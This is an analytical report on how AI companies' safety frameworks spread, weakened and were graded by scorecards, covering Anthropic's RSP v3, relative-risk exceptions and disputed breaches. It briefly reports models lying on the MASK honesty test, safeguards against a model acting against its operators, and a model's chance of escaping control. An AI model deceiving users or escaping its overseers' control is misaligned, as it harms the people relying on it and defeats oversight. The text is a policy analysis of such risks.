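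OpenAI itself moved to a more profitable approach in 2020, when it sold access to GPT-3 through an online interface and kept the trained model private. This gave OpenAI some control over misuse as well as paying customers.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-4 concerned what to disclose about the model rather than who could use it. In its GPT-3 paper, OpenAI had disclosed the model's size and the main sources of its training data. In the GPT-4 report of March 2023, it withheld the size, architecture, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Google similarly published the size of PaLM in 2022 but withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2 in May 2023.

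According to the Washington Post, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff in February 2023 to hold off sharing their research with outsiders. This was a month before the GPT-4 report, which counts against imitation even though the timing otherwise suggests it. More likely, both companies were reacting to ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 meant that publishing research now helped a commercial rival. Secrecy also fails the test of sacrifice, because a company that sells access to a model benefits from hiding how it made the model.

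Companies with a different business disclosed more. Meta, which wanted developers to build on its models, published the size and trained parameters of Llama 2 in July 2023. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described the architecture and training cost of its V3 model in detail. OpenAI was at or near the frontier in both 2019 and 2023, so its position alone can't explain why staged release faded and secrecy lasted. A better explanation is that staged release put a greater burden on the companies that adopted it than secrecy did.

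### How safety frameworks spread

The idea of a safety framework came largely from outside the companies. Holden Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it. METR began as ARC Evals, a small team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous capabilities. It became independent and took its new name in late 2023.

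Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. In its announcement, it credited ARC Evals with originating the broader approach and acknowledged that this approach had inspired its own policy. This is good evidence of outside influence, because whoever does something first usually prefers to keep the credit.

Karnofsky was only partly an outsider. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, but he was married to Anthropic's president, and he joined the company full-time in January 2025. ARC Evals had no authority over Anthropic, but its idea reached the company with help from someone already close to the company's leadership. An equally good design from a stranger might not have had as much influence.

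The table shows when companies and one research institute published their first frameworks. Most of the earlier dates come from *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from GovAI, a research nonprofit in London.

| Date | Who published a framework | What governments had asked for by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Nothing this specific |
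| December 2023 | OpenAI | Britain had asked companies for their safety policies |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | The Seoul summit was four days away |
| Summer 2024 | Magic, Naver | The Seoul signatories had promised frameworks by the next summit |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere, xAI (draft) | The next summit opened in Paris on 10 February |
| Later in 2025 | Nvidia, Shanghai AI Lab, xAI (final version) | The deadline had passed |

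Anthropic (2026) claims some credit for other companies' frameworks, writing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar" ones within a few months of its own. The timing is right for OpenAI, which took three months, but not for Google DeepMind, which took eight.

OpenAI certainly knew about the earlier design, since it explained before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 that it preferred the name "risk-informed development policy" to "responsible scaling policy". But the British government had just asked leading companies to publish their safety policies for the summit, and its own guidance listed "responsible capability scaling" first among its recommended practices. OpenAI could therefore have been responding to Anthropic, to the government, or to ARC Evals, whose idea both had drawn on.

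The Seoul summit explains the timing of the later adopters better than Anthropic's example does. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, about 17 months after Anthropic but only a week before the deadline set at Seoul. Several companies with little else in common published theirs in the same fortnight, including a cloud provider, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate and a Canadian developer of business software. Anthropic's example is unlikely to have persuaded them all at once.

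The example of earlier adopters explains the content better. In Seoul the companies promised to define thresholds for severe risk, to say how they would keep risk below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't. ARC Evals, not governments, had designed that structure, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had shown that large companies would accept something like it. At the summit, sixteen companies promised to adopt by a set date what had been the practice of three. Most plausibly, then, an outsider supplied the design, a frontier company tried it, and governments set the deadline.

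Magic, a small American start-up building coding models, is the closest example of an adopter that governments had not reached. It published a policy in the summer of 2024 and was not among the original sixteen signatories. But its models were far below the thresholds, so the policy required little of it at the time. Google DeepMind published its policy only four days before the summit and must have known about the coming commitments.

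The summit was not enough either. METR at one point counted six signatories without a framework, and nothing happened to those that missed the deadline.

A more burdensome practice may also have spread. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections for some models, including classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky describes the resulting customer complaints about blocked harmless requests, disputes over exemptions and engineering work across many departments. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since deployed similar classifiers. OpenAI, for example, activated its own stronger biological safeguards in July 2025. This passes the test of sacrifice better than publishing a document does, but there is an obvious common cause, because both companies' models were getting better at biology and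 OpenAI's own framework already required stronger safeguards at that point.

### What twelve frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies. GovAI's count of thirteen also includes Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute.

The twelve policies share a common structure. The companies describe capabilities that would pose severe risks, most often help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Many also cover the automation of AI research, which could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. The companies describe how they would protect a model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and prevent misuse after release. They also explain when they would test a model, who inside the company is accountable, and how they would revise the policy. They include conditions for stopping deployment or development, though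 some are much firmer than others.

The companies differ most over what counts as too dangerous. Early versions of Anthropic's policy tied safeguards to what a model could do. Meta asked instead whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous model might stay below Meta's highest threshold if people could cause the same harm without it. Magic and xAI relied more on numerical test scores than the other companies did. The final version of xAI's policy, for example, set a limit of 50% dishonest answers on a test called MASK. That limit is lenient, and although a number is easy to check, a company can meet it without the model being safe. Cohere and Nvidia paid more attention to the ordinary risks of particular uses, such as insecure code or biased decisions, than to catastrophes.

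The companies' documents share a structure but set different thresholds, which suggests that companies adapted a common template to their own products and risk appetite. We can't tell from this pattern whether they took the template from Anthropic or from the Seoul commitments.

METR is also not a neutral judge of how similar the frameworks are. It helped to invent this kind of policy, gave companies examples to work from, and chose the headings for the comparison. Those headings would naturally bring out what the frameworks share. But METR quotes the companies' own texts under each one, so readers can see where a shared heading covers quite different promises.

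### Recruits who report back

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claims that rivals copy Anthropic because they compete with it for staff, a reason that leaves little trace in policies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he described Anthropic's aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* explained how competition for staff leads them to do so.

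The process starts with a practice that outsiders can see and that some researchers like. Amodei calls it X. When a candidate with offers from several companies chooses Anthropic because of X, Amodei asks them to tell the other companies why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He reports that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers and the media.

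The mechanism is plausible because it gives a company information it lacks. A rival can see that it lost a good candidate but not why, and it might otherwise guess that the reason was money. If a few candidates give the same answer, the rival learns that it is losing people because it lacks the practice. The companies don't need to agree on anything, and a rival that doesn't care about safety can still respond because it wants to hire the next candidate.

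Competition for recruits should work best at spreading practices that are easy to notice and copy. A candidate comparing two offers can see whether a company publishes a safety framework, but not whether its managers would follow it under pressure. A rival that wants to stop losing recruits might therefore publish a similar framework without changing how its managers act. This also depends on a shortage of talented people who care about the practice. If most talented people take the highest salary, or the rival has plenty of other applicants, it has no reason to change.

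Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, responded to the essay in December 2026. He called the dynamic "cool" but worried that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite X because they know Anthropic values it, which would give the rival a false idea of how much X matters to recruits. He still thought the effects were usually good.

His worry is reasonable, because the request comes from the chief executive of the company the candidate has just agreed to join. An exaggerated message could still spread a good practice, since rivals act on what they believe. But rivals can survey candidates themselves, and if they found that most had chosen for salary or interesting work, they would start to ignore the story about X, even when it was true.

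The evidence for the mechanism is Amodei's own account. He mentions thousands of candidates but names no practice, rival or date, so readers can't check the timing or wording of any example. He also has an interest in the conclusion, because the race to the top is part of his justification for running a frontier company. He hears only from people who chose Anthropic, and those who turned it down because of something they disliked may be telling its rivals something different.

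After Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to admitting embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. This was public imitation of a rival's practice, but it had no visible connection to recruits.

Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, though he adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind. He acknowledges that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz takes this as an argument against the strategy, because Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices, and he considers even its best practices badly inadequate.

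### Permission to relax

Companies can also copy one another's exceptions. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks in October 2025 took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly, when deciding how much protection their own models needed. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company might conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would add little danger.

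This exception was part of the original design. METR's first post on the subject, which Karnofsky quotes, suggested that companies leave themselves some flexibility in case cautious developers slowed down while careless ones rushed ahead. The table shows how the conditions changed as companies wrote their own versions.

| Text | What would allow a company to relax or continue | What the company would have to do |
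| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's post, 2023 | Rivals' scaling poses unacceptable risk, and every other remedy has failed | Tell staff, board and governments that its own scaling is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe | Consult governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
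| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's model reaches a high or critical capability without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, announce the change, add no meaningful risk and stay more protective than the rival |

Between 2023 and 2025 the trigger changed from an emergency to something that could happen in an ordinary year of competition. OpenAI did not keep METR's most embarrassing condition, an admission that the company's own work was no longer safe, in this form. It added a useful limit by promising to remain more protective than the rival it was responding to.

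Google DeepMind's first framework contained no such exception. In the second version, from February 2025, the company wrote that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept the option of adjusting security if comparable public models had weaker protection.

The spread of this exception looks more like imitation than the spread of the frameworks did, judging by timing and wording. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind added one four months later, and OpenAI added one two months after that. Anthropic's and OpenAI's passages both say that if another developer crosses a line without "equivalent" or "comparable" safeguards, the company may lower its own but must acknowledge this openly. No summit had asked for such a clause. But a company gives up almost nothing by giving itself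 more freedom, so the test of sacrifice doesn't support the case for imitation. Growing competition could also have led each company's lawyers and executives to the same idea separately.

The companies' argument for these exceptions is strongest for deliberate misuse. A terrorist who can already get help from one unprotected model gains little if a second drops its protection. But Williams and colleagues point out that the argument holds only if the terrorist knows about the first model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing by using both. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because two models may be good at different parts of the same task.

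The argument mostly fails for accidents. If a model sometimes gives harmful medical advice, the damage grows with the number of people using it, whatever a rival's model does. The same holds for loss of control. If each of two models has a one percent chance of escaping control, releasing the second roughly doubles the danger.

The exceptions would also be hard to apply honestly. A company would have to establish that the rival's model was as capable, that the rival's safeguards were weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Companies struggle to assess capabilities and safeguards even for their own models. Anthropic activated its stronger protections in May 2025 without being sure that the model had crossed the threshold. A company under commercial pressure would be tempted to overstate how dangerous its rival's model is and how weak the rival's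 safeguards are.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which standards could then decline. One company could abandon a safeguard and the others quickly follow, so that the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. Or companies could relax their safeguards in small steps, each looking harmless next to the last. They compare this to an aircraft manufacturer asking a regulator for lower standards because a competitor's planes had killed more people. Other industries do use relative comparisons, though. European transport rules require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one, which keeps standards from falling.

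These clauses are permissions that a company might never use, but they show what companies expect of each other. In the early frameworks, companies promised protection based on how dangerous a model was. The later clauses made some of that protection depend on what other companies were doing.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic went further with version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contained a general pledge to pause training. In the first version, Anthropic had written that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

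Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides safeguards into two lists. The first covers what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, including keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The second covers what Anthropic believes the whole industry should do, such as protecting model weights from most state-backed thieves. Anthropic promises to work towards the second list but does not commit to following it alone.

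Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it needs time to make a strong case that the risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that case, and it needs time to catch up with their safety. Anthropic has not promised to wait in a close race where at least one competitor is careless.

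Williams and Freund describe this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high level of future protection, which it could lower if rivals did less. It now starts from a lower level, which it will raise if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but that effort would not necessarily include delaying a model.

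In return, Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out public goals the company will grade itself on, and Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. The reports are due every three to six months, and outside experts must review them in certain circumstances.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. The main one was a collective action problem: if one careful company stopped while others continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, but that it wanted to prepare for it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

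Another reason was that it had turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would alarm governments and other companies into acting together, but such unclear evidence didn't do that.

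Some of the promised safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that stopping the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, added a reason from inside the company. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop development, a costly step that he thought would bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were still below the line. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the temptation. His argument is a serious one, because a strict rule does little good if the people applying it have a strong motive to misread the evidence. It also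 supports giving the decision to someone outside the company, which version 3 does only to a limited extent.

He denies that a voluntary pause was ever a main goal of these policies. They were meant to push companies to work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He regrets that the first version gave such a strong impression of a binding commitment.

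Critics answered that Anthropic had encouraged that impression and profited from it. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled that in almost every conversation he had about the policy, Anthropic employees called it an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. He excluded Karnofsky, whose statements to him had been consistent. Williams and Freund quote an earlier version of the policy, in which Anthropic called it "a public commitment" not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. That version also contained the exception for careless rivals, but in a footnote.

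Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), concluded that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on. He preferred an open change to a quiet breach later, but thought the company should stop using the word "commitment" for plans it might revise. He expected that companies and governments would find it harder to trust Anthropic's next promise, and that other developers would be less willing to make sacrifices for safety once the best-known advocate of restraint had accepted the argument for racing.

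A reader replying to Karnofsky disputed Anthropic's claim that the thresholds had failed to produce agreement, arguing that the company never really tried, because an alarm is convincing only if the person raising it gives something up. The reader said Anthropic could have announced that its old commitments were about to apply, that nobody could tell whether its models were dangerous, and that it wanted either government involvement or an agreement among frontier companies. The reader thought that agreement would have required a public action involving a bigger sacrifice than Anthropic made, but did not name one. Karnofsky expected one such action, a unilateral pause, to look like crying wolf while the evidence was still unclear, and believed some competitors would have treated it as an opportunity. Anthropic had not tried a pause when it changed its policy, so nobody knows who was right.

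The critics have a strong case about trust, because a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep gives others little reason to make a similar one. But Anthropic's argument about competition has some merit, and Williams and Freund, who disliked the update at first, came to accept most of it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they valued the new reports. They also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should lobby harder for regulation than Anthropic was.

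Whichever side is right, the change is evidence about the race to the top. Anthropic judged that its example had led other companies to write similar policies and had informed laws requiring them. It made no such claim about the most demanding promise, to stop. By February 2026 Anthropic, which had gone first, was no longer willing to keep that promise unless the other companies did too.

Williams and Freund hope that rivals will copy the Risk Reports and Roadmaps, but they fear that some will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments and add nothing in return. Karnofsky is less worried, because he doesn't believe any frontier company would have slowed down much under such a policy anyway. If companies do respond, they will find it easier to delete a pledge, which takes an afternoon, than to publish a useful Risk Report, which takes months of work and may embarrass them.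 A rival would also have to decide which version to follow, because five of the nine versions listed in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* date from between February and July 2026.

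## What scorecards show about whether companies keep their word

A company's documents show what it promised but not whether it kept the promise. Researchers and advocacy groups try to find out by drawing up checklists and grading companies against them. They can't demand internal records as a regulator might, so they depend largely on what the companies publish.

### The White House commitments

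In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to test their own models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to make AI-generated sound and images identifiable, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

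Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all sixteen companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

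The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at either 17% or 23%. The paper gives both figures because Palantir gets zero in the text and full marks in the scoring table. But a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private, so a low score doesn't show that its weights are easy to steal.

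The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cutoff, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether signing changed what any company did.

The companies' seventh commitment, for example, included "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a product. Wang and colleagues scored this promise using an indicator with two requirements. The company had to identify such a team, and its documents had to show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

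Most companies failed on the second requirement. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team it had created four years earlier, but gave no clear evidence of the team's power. Amazon described training its employees in fairness and privacy, and Anthropic called faster safety work a company goal. OpenAI also failed. Only Google and Inflection earned the point, for documents describing safety assessments before launch and teams with the authority to block malicious users. Inflection, which scored just 37% overall, may have given its safety staff more power than OpenAI did, or may only have described that power more clearly.

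Some points took no effort. Anthropic automatically received all four points for making audio and image content identifiable because it made no audio or image models. All sixteen companies received a point for joining a forum on safety practices because they belonged to the same government consortium. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

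A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its word, either, because apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence of what they did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require such evidence, and praise a web page where Anthropic matches each of its commitments to what it has done.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices, whether or not the companies promised to follow them. Its staff collect evidence from company documents, safety tests and news reports, and survey each company about matters it may not disclose publicly, such as its whistleblowing policy. They then give all the evidence to a panel of outside experts.

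The reviewers give each company a letter grade in up to six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI), governance, and information sharing. They grade against an absolute standard, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them within each area and then across areas. It publishes the averages but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

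The table compares two editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The December 2025 edition had eight reviewers and 35 indicators, and the July 2026 edition had seven reviewers and 37 indicators. Zhipu AI is now called Z.ai.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
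| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI's letter grade fell because its average dropped by 0.03, and one passage of the July report still gives it a C+. The drops at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to dismiss, but even they may partly reflect changes in the Index. Between the two editions, the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a few of the reviewers changed.

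In July the reviewers complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused mainly on this complaint. The grades barely reflect the weakened pledges. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's average grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−. Reviewers praised the new version's detailed definitions and outside review of risk reports, which apparently outweighed the missing pledge. The reviewers' comments are a better guide than the grade to whether Anthropic kept its word.

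### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model used to build many different products. Since 2023, a team from Stanford and other universities has scored the developers of these models on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and usage. The second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), reported a large improvement. The third, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reported that most of that improvement had disappeared.

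| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Indicators | Average out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers' searches | Original 100 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports by the companies | The same 100 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports by seven companies, searches for six | Revised | 41 |

The indicators stayed the same in 2024, so they can't explain the rise in scores. All eight developers that the team had scored before improved, by 19 points on average. But in 2023 the researchers looked for information that was already public, while in 2024 they asked companies to report it, which let companies reveal things for the first time. On average, each company's report contained new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Five of the 19 companies that the team contacted didn't take part, so the 2024 average covers only those willing to answer.

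The drop in scores in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers also changed the questions. They asked in more detail how companies acquire training data, and added indicators on usage and monitoring. Training data and usage are among the subjects companies disclose least about, so the new questions probably lowered scores even where a company's openness hadn't changed.

The list of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered with low scores, including 14 each for Midjourney and xAI. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been roughly 49, so they account for about half of the fall.

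Some of the decline was real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025. All six faced the same questions, so harder questions alone wouldn't reverse the order, although the new ones may have suited some companies better than others.

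Whoever writes the questions strongly influences which companies do well. IBM scored 95 on the 2025 transparency index, the highest score in the index's history, but only 53% on the White House commitments. OpenAI led the White House scoring and was in the middle of the transparency index. The cutoff dates differ by about a year, but the results probably differ mainly because the transparency index has many questions about training data, which the White House commitments didn't cover.

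The Future of Life Institute's choices are more open to criticism, because some of its indicators concern its own activities. It grades companies on whether they answered its survey and whether they endorsed its October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company trying to build superintelligence is unlikely to sign. The Index also covers companies' positions on safety legislation, and one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which helped sponsor SB 53. Not every reviewer grades every area, and the grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether she graded that one. The Index may still be right about which companies are doing better, but a low grade partly reflects disagreement with the institute's views.

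### Breaches of companies' own frameworks

Checking a company against its own rules avoids some of these problems, because the company chose the standard. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several apparent breaches recorded by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. The group campaigns for stronger rules, so its interpretations deserve the same caution as the companies' defences.

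The case against xAI is the simplest. A week after publishing the final version of its framework in August 2025, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the MASK test. The framework's limit was 50%. xAI answered that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that coding models often act on their own, which arguably makes dishonesty more dangerous. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. xAI may have made that model more honest to comply with the framework, or it may have done just enough to pass the test.

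OpenAI and its critics disagree about what its rule meant. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against the model itself acting against its operators' intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. OpenAI's defence is weak even on its own interpretation, because it said it had no robust way to measure such independence and so couldn't show that the model fell outside the rule.

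The dispute with Google is partly about the facts. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further evaluations, and that these had confirmed the launch was safe.

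Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week after the update, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The stronger complaint is that Google published no evaluation when it made such a large improvement, so outsiders couldn't check its assurance.

Gallagher criticizes Anthropic for changing its rules rather than breaking them. Besides dropping its general pledge to pause, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic could therefore comply with the law while changing its more demanding promises whenever it liked. Anthropic's argument about careless rivals explains why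 it dropped the pledge, but not why it put so little in the legally binding document.

No independent body settled any of these disputes before the models reached users. The scorecards didn't help much either. In December 2025, about three months after xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit, the Future of Life Institute listed the publication of xAI's framework as progress, but objected that the framework didn't explain what would happen when a model crossed a threshold.

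### Whether scoring changes conduct

Companies disclose more when graders ask them to. The new information in the 2024 transparency reports is good evidence of this, because companies prepared those reports for the index. This information earned AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer about half of their points. According to Wan and colleagues, the request also led companies to set up internal processes for deciding what to disclose. But companies had little to lose by revealing much of the information. Several, for example, merely confirmed that they had used no human labour to create training data.

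The AI Safety Index had a similar effect. In the December 2025 edition, xAI and Z.ai shared more about how they assess risk than in the previous one. Z.ai also allowed outside evaluators to publish their results without censorship, which is a larger concession than completing a survey. Anthropic and Google DeepMind completed the survey too, and told the institute more about their whistleblowing policies. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's press release (Cumming, 2025), announced that five companies had participated "for the first time". This probably means five had never participated at once, because xAI had answered an earlier survey.

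Meta didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's December survey, and the institute recommended that it answer the next one. Meta did, and its overall grade rose. But reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to risk had changed after new leaders took over, and the institute observed that companies were updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Either the new leadership or the deadlines could explain the improvement without the Index.

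Several of the gains didn't last. xAI stopped answering the survey in 2026, and the July reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Z.ai did answer, but its grade for risk assessment fell from D+ to F. It had said in 2025 that it was developing a plan for existential risk, but by July 2026 it still had not published a safety framework. Anthropic prepared its own report for the 2024 transparency index but left the researchers to find the information themselves in 2025. Companies can evidently stop cooperating with a grader without much trouble.

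Graders have had less success with practices that demand more of companies. One measure in the Index is whether companies run human uplift trials, controlled experiments on how much a model helps people cause harm. In December the institute criticised Anthropic for omitting one from its latest assessment, and in July it found that no company had run one for the flagship model it graded. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. In December the institute had also urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state safety laws, but in July reviewers still described both as fairly hostile to such laws.

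Whistleblowing policies are a partial exception. By the time the December edition appeared, Anthropic had promised to publish its policy soon, and by July it had done so. Publishing the policy exposes a company to more criticism than answering a survey, since employees can hold managers to it. But SB 53 had introduced whistleblower protections in January 2026, and another nonprofit was working on the subject, so the Index was at most one of several influences.

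To separate these influences, researchers would need similar companies that nobody had graded. Raji and Buolamwini came close with a study of face recognition. About a year earlier, Buolamwini and Gebru had tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found that they worked much worse for some demographic groups than others. The new study tested those three companies again and added Amazon and Kairos. As Bommasani and colleagues recount, the original three had narrowed their gaps considerably, while Amazon and Kairos had gaps about as large as the others had started with. General progress in the technology would have helped all five, so the first test probably made a difference. Both studies also measured how well the products worked, which a company can't improve by writing a better document.

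There is nothing comparable for AI safety practices. The scorecards cover the best-known developers, and ungraded companies make a poor comparison group because they tend to be smaller, less visible and less exposed to regulators. Newcomers to the transparency index aren't a clean comparison group either, because they could see from earlier editions which disclosures earned points. Interviews can fill part of the gap. Kogen interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups about a 2018 ranking of technology companies on privacy and free expression, and concluded that the ranking had clear influence, partly because campaigners could use it.

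Graders could produce better evidence by taking a larger group of similar companies and randomly choosing which ones to publish grades for in the first year and which in the second. They would have to assess both groups from the start but withhold the second group's results for a year. This would be hard with frontier companies, because there are few of them and each can see how the others are treated. It would be easier with the many smaller developers that build on their models.

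## What studies of lawmaking show about who writes the rules

Scorecards can embarrass a company that ignores its own safety framework, while laws can impose fines. Between July 2025 and June 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union approved rules calling for frontier developers to have such frameworks. Companies wrote the first frameworks, so comparing those with the rules shows how much lawmakers borrowed. Explaining why they borrowed requires other evidence, including interviews with people who work on AI policy and press reports of private lobbying.

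### From company policy to statute

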